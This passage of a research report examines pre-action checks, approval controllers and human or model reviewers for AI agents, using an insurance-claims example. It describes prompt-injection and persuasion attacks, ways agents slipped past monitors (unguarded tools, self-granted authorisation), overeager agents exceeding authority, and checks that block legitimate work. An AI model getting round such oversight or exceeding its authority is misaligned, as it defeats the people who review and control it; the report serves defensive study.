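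A better fallback can reduce D. An insurer could pay the undisputed part of a claim and hold the rest. A hospital could continue the previous dose while it calls a doctor, provided that dose is still safe. Someone has to work out these fallbacks beforehand for each kind of action and make sure that a reviewer answers in time. But fallbacks are simpler and far fewer than possible actions, so validators can test them much more thoroughly than they can test the agent.

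### The gap between check and use

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. In the classic attack, a program confirms that a user may open a file, and the user swaps the file before the program opens it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for the same weakness in agents. They checked 66 simulated office tasks that needed at least two tool calls for cases where a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read was unchanged. They counted 56 such tasks. In these, a change between the two calls could cause an error, but the count does not show that one occurred. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only one other paper on the problem, which showed that attackers could exploit it in ten open-source browser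 agents.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three remedies with GPT-4o, now an old model. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of exposed plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic detector caught only 14% of the exposed sequences in the agent's own plans, partly because it used descriptions of the tools but not the user's request. Combining two tools into one operation worked much better, cutting the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. Tools can be combined this way only where the agent doesn't need to interpret the first result.

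How much a shorter gap helps depends on what causes the change. If adjusters revise the estimate on an open claim once every 30 days on average, at random times, the chance of a revision within t days is 1 − e^(−t/30). That is about 6% for a two-day wait between approval and payment, but about one in 1.5 million for a gap of 1.7 seconds. Gaps of a few seconds therefore matter mainly when an attacker can time the change. For ordinary business approvals, the days between approval and payment are the larger problem.

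### Approvals tied to the facts behind them

Bhadane and colleagues designed their controller for these longer gaps. They distinguish an *approval*, which a person or an authorised agent gives, from an *allowance*, the controller's current permission to act on it. On the $4,800 claim, the mechanism works like this:

1. The agent approves $4,800. The controller stores every input to that decision, including the estimate, the $5,000 limit, the agent's authority and the version of each rule, and issues an allowance.
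2. The revised estimate of $7,200 enters an ordered log to which staff and programs can only add. Because the estimate is one of the stored inputs, the controller cancels the allowance and runs the decision again.
3. The new amount requires senior approval, so the payment waits while a reviewer looks at the claim.
4. Just before the payment goes out, the program that holds the bank credentials asks the controller whether a current allowance exists.

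A new phone number for the claimant would not cancel the allowance, because the phone number was not an input. If the estimate rose to $7,200 and then returned to its original value, the old allowance would still be void, because the log would contain a record of the change.

A simple threshold check at payment would also have caught this claim. A second example, invented by Bhadane and colleagues, shows more clearly what the stored inputs add. A commercial property worth $8.2 million has three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. A senior underwriter reviews all three and approves the policy. An inspector then reports a fourth. The property's value has not changed and a senior approval is on file, so a simple check would let the agent issue the policy. The stored inputs show that the underwriter approved the case when it had only three exceptions. A check just before the policy is issued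 could also detect this if it kept its own record of what each approval covered.

The mechanism also cancels some approvals needlessly. If an estimate rises from $4,800 to $4,900, the payment is still within the agent's authority, but the controller has to issue a new allowance. This happened in one of the 15 faultless cases in the team's scripted replay.

### The dispatch theorem

Bhadane and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, every irreversible or externally binding action the controller manages has a current decision permitting it at the moment of dispatch. No such action can be dispatched on a stale approval, because every one must go through the controller, every relevant change has already reached the log, any such change cancels the approval, and nothing can enter the log between the final check and the dispatch. The conclusion follows so directly that the theorem is most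 useful as a list of what an organisation has to get right.

| Assumption | In plain words | How it could fail for the $4,800 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Complete interception | No managed action can take effect except through the controller | A clerk pays the claim through the bank's website |
| Authoritative event ingestion | Every relevant change reaches the log, with the right label, before any action that depends on it | The new estimate sits in an adjuster's inbox overnight |
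| Immutable governance artifacts | Nobody alters past entries, stored inputs or old versions of the rules | An administrator overwrites the $5,000 limit without creating a new version |
| Defined dispatch semantics | The final check and the dispatch happen as one step, with no new log entry in between | The estimate arrives a few milliseconds after the check, and the payment still goes out |

The second assumption looks the hardest to satisfy. Engineers can largely secure the other three through access settings and ordinary database techniques, but they cannot make an adjuster enter an estimate promptly. If the adjuster is late, the insurer pays based on outdated facts even though the controller works as designed.

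Labelling changes correctly also requires a complete list of inputs. Suppose the limit falls to $4,000 while a claimant is under investigation for fraud, but nobody listed investigations as an input. If an investigation opened after a payment was approved, the approval would stay in force. Listing more inputs reduces this risk but cancels more approvals unnecessarily.

The guarantee also ends when the program sends the payment. The estimate may change while the bank is processing the payment. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the program may retry and pay twice, unless each payment carries a unique key that lets the bank recognise a duplicate.

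### Deciding where to enforce a rule

These limits mean that some rules do not belong in a pre-action check at all. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose a four-part test for deciding where to place a rule:

- **Observability:** can the system observe the relevant event before or at the moment of action?
- **Decidability:** is the rule clear enough to automate without unacceptable ambiguity?
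- **Timeliness:** can the system intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- **Attestability:** if enforcement is imperfect, can someone still reconstruct the evidence afterwards?

A rule that passes the first three parts is a candidate for a pre-action check. One that fails any of them but passes the fourth belongs mainly in audit. If people disagree about what the rule means, it needs human judgement. If nobody can observe the event or reconstruct it, the organisation has to deal with it when designing or buying the system. The table applies the test to four possible rules for the claims agent.

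| Rule | Observable | Decidable | Timely | Attestable | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments above $5,000 need senior approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pre-action check |
| The insurer answers every claim within 30 days | Yes | Yes | No, because blocking an action cannot produce an answer | Yes | Deadline alerts and audit |
| Payouts are fair across postcodes | Not from one payment | Only in part | No | Yes | Audit and human review |
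| The supplier did not train the model on customers' files | No | Yes | No | Often not | Choice of supplier |

The answers depend partly on how the insurer builds the system, since narrower tools make more actions observable. Koch and Wellbrock derived the test from 24 sources without running an experiment, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured whether different people would place the same rule the same way. They also warn against forcing a rule into an automatic check. In one example, a purchasing agent blocks every supplier outside the approved catalogue, including one needed in an emergency. Koch's related checklist also covers reversibility.

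### A permitted action that is still wrong

A rule can pass all four parts of the test and still let through a bad payment. Suppose an adjuster inspects a cracked wall, concludes that a storm caused the damage and estimates the repair at $4,800. The policy covers storms but excludes subsidence, which is the real cause. The file is complete and consistent, the adjuster is qualified, the estimate has not changed and the amount is below the limit, so the controller issues an allowance. The insurer then pays for damage that it does not cover.

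All the assumptions of the dispatch theorem hold here. Bhadane and colleagues state that their controller can establish whether the required evidence is present, where it came from and whether it agrees with the other recorded facts, but not whether a professional's conclusion is correct. The same applies if a program misreads an estimate of $48,000 as $4,800, because the controller will correctly apply the $5,000 limit to the wrong number. Comparing the figure with the original document could catch that error. To catch the mistake about the wall, someone with the right expertise would have to question the adjuster's conclusion, and probably look at the wall again.

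## Experiments on automatic checks before an action

Researchers have tested pre-action checks on bank transfers, insurance approvals, customer service, robots and military medical flights, nearly always in simulation. In most tests, the check stopped all or almost all of the actions its rules forbade. A check that sees every action and has correct facts should do that, so the more informative results concern the permitted work it also stopped and the errors found in its rules or facts.

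### A bank agent and 879 failed attacks

*Before the Tool Call* describes the Open Agent Passport, a signed record of what one agent may do. A sample passport lets an agent fetch web pages, read files and make payments of up to $5,000 each. When the agent requests a tool call, the surrounding software holds the request while a policy program works through these steps:

1. Confirm that the passport is genuine and active.
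2. Look for this kind of action among the passport's permissions, and refuse if it is missing.
3. Find the written policy for this kind of action, and refuse if there is none.
4. Confirm that the agent's identity has strong enough verification for that policy.
5. Compare the details of the call, such as the amount and the recipient, with each rule, and refuse if the call breaks one.
6. Otherwise allow the call, and sign a record of the decision.

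These steps use no language model, so the same call, passport and policy always produce the same result. The specification also provides for sending a call to a person, but the tested version did not include this.

The test was a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The policy program made 4,437 decisions over 1,151 sessions. At the easiest of five levels, the policy allowed any recipient and set high limits, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. At the hardest level, which carried a $5,000 prize, none of 879 attempts succeeded. In several sessions, contestants convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, but the policy program blocked the model's request because the amount was too high or the recipient was not on the list.

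The difference between 74.6% and zero is mostly due to the permissions set at each level. The policy at the hardest level gave the agent "zero capabilities" and a limit of $0, so the program would have refused a legitimate transfer too. At the easiest level, it allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it. The contest shows that the program enforced both policies and that no contestant found a way round it. It doesn't show that the program can distinguish fraudulent transfers from legitimate ones, because neither policy required it to. A better test would have given the agent real customers to pay and counted the legitimate payments that the program refused.

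Zero successes in 879 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, by the 3/n rule. This limit assumes that future attackers resemble the contestants, who volunteered and relied mainly on persuasion. The founder of APort Technologies, which develops and runs the system, wrote the paper and has a commercial interest in the result.

The check took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network time. A typical tool call takes from 200 milliseconds to several seconds. Other systems in this section report delays of a few milliseconds or less for rules that need no person or language model, so computing time is unlikely to determine whether an organisation can use a check.

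### Four permitted calls and one forbidden flight

The tested version of the passport judges each call alone, so it would let through both halves of the split $9,000 payment. (A draft of the next version adds running totals.) Totals don't help when the steps are of different kinds, as in an example from Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. An agent arranges flights to evacuate casualties. Under its rules, an aircraft that displays the protective medical marking must carry nothing outside its medical function. The agent makes four calls:

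1. It requests the marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It amends the load list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", and only the free text mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each call is permissible on its own, but together they send ammunition across the front line under a protective emblem. Refusing the fourth call requires knowing that the aircraft received the marking earlier, that it is leaving friendly airspace, and that the free text describes ammunition. Kekatos and colleagues built separate monitors for history, location and text. A program combines their verdicts and acts on the most severe. It first tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the result is acceptable.

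The team ran nine attacks and nine harmless missions, each a sequence of several calls.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless missions with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Rules for single calls | 67% | 33% |
| Any one monitor | 78% | 0% |
| Best pair of monitors | 33% | 0% |
| All three, refusing definite violations | 11% | 0% |
| All three, refusing suspected violations too | 0% | 0% |

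Because the single-call rules had no memory, they blocked the release of a casualty's record even when someone had authorised it, and they missed violations that depended on earlier steps. The team wrote these rules itself, modelling them on a rule language called AgentSpec. The comparison is a little unfair because AgentSpec rules can check the agent's earlier steps.

With only nine attacks, zero misses is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 30%. The team generated 400 more scenarios by varying details such as distances, deadlines and authorisations. The full check missed no attack and refused no harmless mission, which lowers the upper limit on each error rate to about 2%. These limits apply to variations on attacks that the team designed against its own rules. The text monitor uses a fixed list of words, so an attacker could get past it by describing the ammunition differently.

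In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested whether it matters what kind of program applies the rules. They compared three versions of the check: a set of formal logic rules, an ordinary program with hand-written conditions, and a language model with written instructions. Each version judged the same 20 scenarios, eight of which had several steps. In one scenario, an agent reads records from a company database and then updates a project page on GitHub. Either step may be fine on its own, but doing them in that order can send company records to an outside service. All three versions judged all 20 scenarios correctly.

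Ravindran and Deochake then removed the rules about combinations from the ordinary program. It still judged every single-step scenario correctly but allowed four forbidden workflows. The language model, without its explicit rules, wrongly blocked four scenarios and wrongly allowed one. The content of the rules therefore mattered more than the kind of program. They acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that each version applies the rules as intended. Even for a random sample, 20 correct answers would be consistent with an error rate as high as 14%.

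### Approvals that go out of date

The scripted replay by Bhadane and colleagues covers approvals that go stale, like the one in the $4,800 claim. It has 42 cases, 27 of which contain a fault. The table compares the researchers' controller with the simpler design, which decides once without rechecking.

| Outcome | Decides once | Rechecks after relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful effects, out of 23 actions that the final facts ruled out | 15 | 1 |
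| Actions sent to a person, out of 43 proposed | 5 | 14 |
| Faultless cases held up needlessly, out of 15 | 0 | 1 |

In the one remaining harmful case, the facts changed after the controller released the action but before the outside system completed it, so the controller could only arrange compensation. Both designs caught the eight failures that were already present when the agent proposed the action. The whole difference in results comes from later changes, which the researchers built the simpler design to ignore. The fall from 15 harmful cases to 1 therefore measures the benefit of checking again, and an insurer might get much of that benefit by applying the current rules once more just before each payment.

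The share of actions sent to a person rose from 12% to 33%. An insurer can't use that figure to plan staffing, because most of the cases contained a deliberate fault and most real claims do not. But the extra work falls on reviewers, and the next section covers how reliable they are under load.

Rechecking after every change to a file would create even more work. In five further cases, the researchers added 10 to 20 irrelevant events after each approval. A version that reacted to any change made 74 fresh decisions and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily, while the selective controller made no fresh decisions. On the original 42 cases, both found the same 15 stale approvals. However, the selective controller relies on a list of relevant facts, and the same people wrote both the list and the test cases, so the replay does not measure how often a real list would leave something out.

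### What blocking costs

The share of ordinary work that a check allows is a harder test of it than the share of attacks it stops. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) measured both for their system, FORGE (called PCAS in an earlier version of the paper). FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Rules can follow these links. For example, one rule blocks an email to an outside address if the email depends, even indirectly, on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file.

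In a small trial, an agent had to summarise an outside document that contained hidden instructions to send secret files to an attacker. When its only protection was a written warning, it sent the files in all five runs. With FORGE, it never sent them, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Microsoft reports a smaller difference. A defensive prompt cut forbidden behaviour from 8% to 6%, and a policy written as program code cut it to zero.

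The larger trial used AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks in which some tool outputs contain planted instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model. In every configuration below, the software repeated the user's original request after each batch of tool outputs, which is a simple defence in itself.

| Added check | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
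|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A language model picks the allowed tools for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, rules on where each instruction and destination came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, strict rules on information flow | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The strict rules block any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material, which prevents much office work. The more flexible rules check whether the user requested the effect and whether the destination came from an acceptable source. Under the flexible rules, the task completion rate is nearly thirty percentage points higher than under the strict rules, but still about twenty points lower than with no added check.

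Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one task in ten contains an attack. Per 100 tasks, the flexible rules would prevent about 1.3 successful attacks and leave about 20 more tasks unfinished, so they would be worthwhile if a successful attack did more harm than 15 unfinished tasks. If only one task in a thousand contained an attack, a successful attack would have to do about 1,600 times as much harm as an unfinished task. An attack on an agent that reads email from strangers and can move money might do that much harm, but an attack on one that books meeting rooms probably would not.

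In customer service, by contrast, FORGE improved the results. On τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench test of customer service agents, it raised the share of airline tasks completed from 74.7% to 81.5%, and of retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%. The share of airline tasks completed on all four tries rose from 58% to 67%, although one of the three models did worse. Results probably improved overall because the rules came from the benchmark's own policies for bookings and refunds, so an action that broke one would often have made the task fail anyway. After a refusal, the agent received the reason and could try something else. In a drug-safety system, FORGE also eliminated all 40 unapproved database queries that agents had made over 15 runs, and every final answer was still correct.

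A check is sometimes right to stop an agent from finishing its task. Kekatos and colleagues ran 400 simulated missions with a planner that did not know the rules about who may receive casualty records. Without the check, the planner broke the rules in 77% of missions and always delivered the record. With the check, it never broke them, and deliveries fell to 85%. In the 60 failed missions, no permitted facility was in reach, so stopping was correct. But when a small language model did the planning, the check refused an average of 4.6 calls in each harmless mission, compared with 2.4 in missions with an attack. These averages are rough because each condition had only 12 missions, but they suggest that the check may often refuse calls from honest agents.

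### Writing the rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing the rules that all these systems enforce. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, if the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent must ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a predefined action instead, or have the model reconsider.

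With hand-written rules, a simulated household robot completed none of its hazardous tasks, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Results were more mixed for an agent that writes and runs code, which tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests. The rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 they did not flag, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the expected flaw. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

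These figures are close to a best case, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks that they then tested. For a harder test, they had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For code, it saw a tenth of the cases, and its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky ones. For driving, it saw no examples, and its rules prevented five of the eight violations. The mistakes went in both directions:

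- A rule against dangerous pouring stopped the robot from pouring anything, including water onto a houseplant.
- A rule to protect system files covered only the files named in the examples.
- A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.

Newer models would probably write better rules than o1, which was already available in early 2025. But a person who reads a rule about the fast lane has to think of the other lanes to notice what is missing. Palumbo and colleagues, whose system can also use a language model to translate written policies into formal rules, therefore recommend one review for requirements that no rule covers and another for rules that no requirement justifies. Neither review would find a requirement that the original policy left out.

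When no rule covers an action, the outcome depends on a default. The Open Agent Passport refuses any action for which it finds no policy, while FORGE and *Tether* let whoever writes the policy choose the default. If the default blocks work, staff will soon complain, whereas an action allowed by default may go unnoticed until an audit. Refusal is therefore the better default for payments and deletions, if someone is available to deal with the complaints.

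Engineers can also introduce mistakes when they turn a correct rule into a program. In the casualty-evacuation study, the generated scenarios revealed a fault that the hand-written ones had not exposed. An early version of the check refused all 33 harmless missions in which someone had properly authorised a data feed, because two parts of the program looked up the authorisation under different names. The team corrected this before producing its final figures. Checks therefore need validation too, including on plenty of harmless cases. Validating a check is easier than validating an agent, because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time.

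### Ways round the check, and false facts

Kekatos and colleagues also attacked their own check and got past it. Three of the five tools that could place a casualty's record on a computer system did not go through the location monitor, so an agent could copy a record straight to a forbidden system. They found one of these gaps during a test run, when an agent took the steps in an unexpected order without any attacker directing it.

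In a second attack, the agent gave itself the authority to release a record and then released it. The team fixed this by storing who had issued each authorisation and ignoring any that came from the agent. The rules had all been correct, but the checks failed because they did not intercept every action and accepted authorisations from the wrong source. These failures happened in a small simulated system that specialists had built to study this problem. An insurer whose payments can leave through several older systems would have more routes to find and close. FORGE has a similar limit: it does not detect an action if the agent's code opens a network connection directly instead of using one of the monitored libraries.

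False facts are harder to block, because they often reach the check through the permitted channel. The Open Agent Passport's sample refund policy requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and refuses the refund if the code is not on an approved list. All three values come from the agent's request. The program can confirm that "damaged goods" is an approved reason, but not that anything was damaged, so a fraudster who convinces the agent of the damage will get the refund. FORGE's airline rules similarly take the reason for a cancellation from what the customer said.

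Some facts are uncertain even when everyone is honest. In an example from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, an agent redacts one file, merges it with another and emails the result to an outside vendor. Whether the email is safe depends partly on whether the redaction removed everything sensitive. FORGE has to reduce this question to yes or no before it applies a rule. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that future versions could account for the uncertainty when deciding, so that a doubtful redaction might lead to human review instead of automatic release.

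### What the experiments leave unmeasured

The table compares how far each study tested three sources of trouble.

| Study | Legitimate work blocked | Missing or faulty rules | Wrong input facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agent Passport | Not measured | Not tested | Refuses incomplete requests; false values not tested |
| 42-case replay | 1 of 15 faultless cases held | Not tested | Not tested |
| ToolGuardian | No permitted scenario blocked, out of a catalogue of 20 | 12 to 16 of 20 correct after researchers removed rules | Not tested |
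| AgentSpec | Safe robot tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | Model-written rules missed 13% of risky code | Not tested |
| FORGE (formerly PCAS) | AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% | Assumes correct rules | Assumes correct facts |
| Casualty evacuation | None of 9 harmless missions | Found and repaired three unguarded tools | Found and repaired one forged authorisation |

None of the six studies took place in a regulated business with real customers. The contest came closest to real conditions because its attackers were people trying to win money, but the agent had no legitimate payments to make. Each team also chose its own mixture of harmful and harmless cases. An insurer therefore can't use the results to estimate how many bad payments a check would prevent in a year, or how many good ones it would delay. The generated evacuation scenarios produced no refusals of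 harmless missions, but that result is still compatible with a false refusal rate of 2%. If that rate applied to the claims agent's 50,000 daily actions, staff would have to sort out 1,000 needless refusals every day.

An insurer could measure much of this by running a check alongside its existing process for a few months without letting it block payments. The check would list the payments it would have held, and auditors would examine those and a random sample of the others. The insurer would then have a false alarm rate and an estimate of missed errors for its own claims, including errors caused by wrong facts in the file. To learn how the agent responds to a refusal, the insurer would have to let the check block real payments, and could begin with small ones.

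## Experiments and field data on people and models as reviewers

A program can check a payment against a $5,000 limit but can't judge whether a customer's story is plausible, so some pending actions have to go to a reviewer. In the 42-case replay, a third did. The reviewer can be a person or another AI model, and sometimes the agent itself requests the review before it acts.

### Whether agents ask

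*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests when agents ask for permission, using 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario gives an instruction, context and one proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In 48 matched pairs, the two scenarios differ in reversibility, the stakes, who will see the result, or whether the user requested the action. In one pair, a user wants generated files cleared out of a downloads folder, and the proposed action either moves a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or deletes it permanently.

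Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and ten models agreed with the majority label 51% to 73% of the time. This score is a poor measure of judgement, because a crude keyword rule that Pochampally wrote after seeing the benchmark scored higher than eight of the models, even though its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The students were also unanimous on only 79 scenarios.

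A second experiment is more informative about agents at work because each model had to choose its own action. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and asking the user was always an option. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action in the same scenarios. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash from 40.0% to 6.7%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. But an insurer that showed its agent a list of payments and asked which ones need approval would probably overestimate how often the agent stops to ask when processing claims.

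The models did much better when a written policy settled the answer. For example, a calendar policy might let the agent move a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. Three models worked through 96 such cases under three conditions. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and their accuracy on cases where they should ask.

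| Model | Policy in ordinary language | Policy in structured form | Correct decision supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.6% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 98.5% | 100% |

No model took an action that the policy reserved for approval. The mistakes were needless questions or unusable answers. In each condition, each model had only 108 trials where it should have asked, so the true breach rate could still be up to about 3%. Rewriting the policy in structured form made no reliable difference.

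Agents therefore follow clear rules well, but a fixed program can enforce most of those rules. Questions from an agent would be most useful where the rules are unclear, and Pochampally found the models least dependable there. Even when judging a proposed action, they chose to act in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where most of the three students would have stopped. The scenarios are artificial, the reference group is small, and stronger models have come out since. Still, an organisation would be unwise to rely on the agent to decide which cases reach a reviewer.

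Asking seems to help. Pochampally cites another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they had asked first. Anthropic found that in real use its coding agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches.

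The agent also has to ask a question that the reviewer's answer settles. Pochampally replied to 227 of the agents' questions with a fixed approval. Agents took the action after 97.5% of the 120 simple requests for permission. In the other 107 questions, they offered alternatives, asked about timing or also requested a fact, and they acted after only a third of the timing questions. An approval screen with just two buttons would handle such questions badly.

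### Automation bias

People who review a machine's recommendation often accept it when they shouldn't. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that this tendency, called *automation bias*, leads to. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

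Some of the best measurements of how people review AI output come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

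These radiologists had the image in front of them, so they could have reached the right answer without help. A claims reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is in a weaker position. But the AI product was simulated and the radiologists weren't treating patients, so the size of the effect in practice could differ.

*Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and that 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help and sometimes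 increases trust in a wrong recommendation.

Training gives some protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a strong effect of training level among radiology residents, though it tested only 20, who worked from written descriptions instead of images. But even the very experienced readers in the mammogram experiment misjudged more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. An organisation can formally meet a legal duty of human oversight by putting a qualified person at the last step and still let most errors through.

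### What a 97% approval rate shows

Coding agents provide field data on people who approve actions one at a time. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a rate of 93%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and someone who never reads them approves 100%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But a plan also gives them much more to disagree with, and many rejections are probably about preference rather than safety.

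Planting a known error is a much better test. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a language model, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

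The testers stopped only six commands that the automatic reviewer had allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, an improvement of about half a percentage point, but a person would have had to read every prompt.

Anthropic sells the product and wanted to make automatic review the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The experiment also didn't measure how many harmless commands the testers or the automatic reviewer would have refused. Even so, the testers caught 13.6% of the clearly dangerous commands, so developers could be much more careful than they were and still miss most of them.

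Frequent permission prompts also drive people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can run almost anything on a computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found in OpenAI's internal traffic that a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command that starts with "python", a rule that permits any Python program.

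Some of these users may be supervising by watching the agent and stepping in when needed, instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that people with about 750 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with 20% for newer users, but also interrupted the agent more often (in 9% of turns, compared with 5%). This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that edits code, because the user can undo most of its mistakes, but a poor one for payments that leave the bank within seconds.

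### Models as reviewers

The automatic reviewer in Claude Code works in two stages. A fast first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons about the same information before deciding. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip both stages. OpenAI's reviewer judges only actions that would leave the agent's normal sandbox.

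The table compares published error rates. "Overeager" actions are those in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Reviewer | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first stage alone | 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions | 8.5% of 10,000 real actions |
| Anthropic, both stages | 17% of the same 52 | 0.4% of the same 10,000 |
| Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI | 9.7% of invented overeager actions | About 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |

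Adding the second stage removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the number of bad actions missed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it counts any action a user approved as harmless, and users approve nearly everything. The approval rate is a very poor measure of review quality. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, and still catches about 90% of the invented overeager actions.

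In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to letting it overwrite the project's history. Changes to the prompt that fixed this had drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. The system missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. This is far above 17%, partly because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous. Many of the risky changes were also made through file edits, which the reviewer never saw. A better reviewer would not fix this problem, which violates Anderson's requirement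 that every attempt pass through the monitor.

Attackers can also target the reviewer. Apollo Research ran invented attacks against Claude Code's reviewer, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes in response. Trębacz and colleagues, who report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, do not expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

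An agent and the model reviewing it may also share weaknesses, as most of the models Kelly and colleagues tested did on one spatial puzzle. A second model's approval is therefore weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be.

A reviewer could examine an agent's internal activity as well as its actions. This is becoming more attractive because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic already runs production monitors that read a model's internal activity, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

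### Nine real alerts out of 509

Even a reviewer with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if bad actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and a reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The reviewer would flag 9 bad actions and about 500 others.

- Of the 10 bad actions, it flags 9.
- Of the 9,990 harmless actions, it flags about 500.
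- Of the roughly 509 alerts, 9 are real, or about one in 57.

Catching all ten bad actions would barely change that proportion, but reducing false alarms has a much larger effect. At the rates Anthropic measured for both stages, the reviewer would catch about 8 of the 10 bad actions and flag only 40 harmless ones, so about one alert in six would be real.

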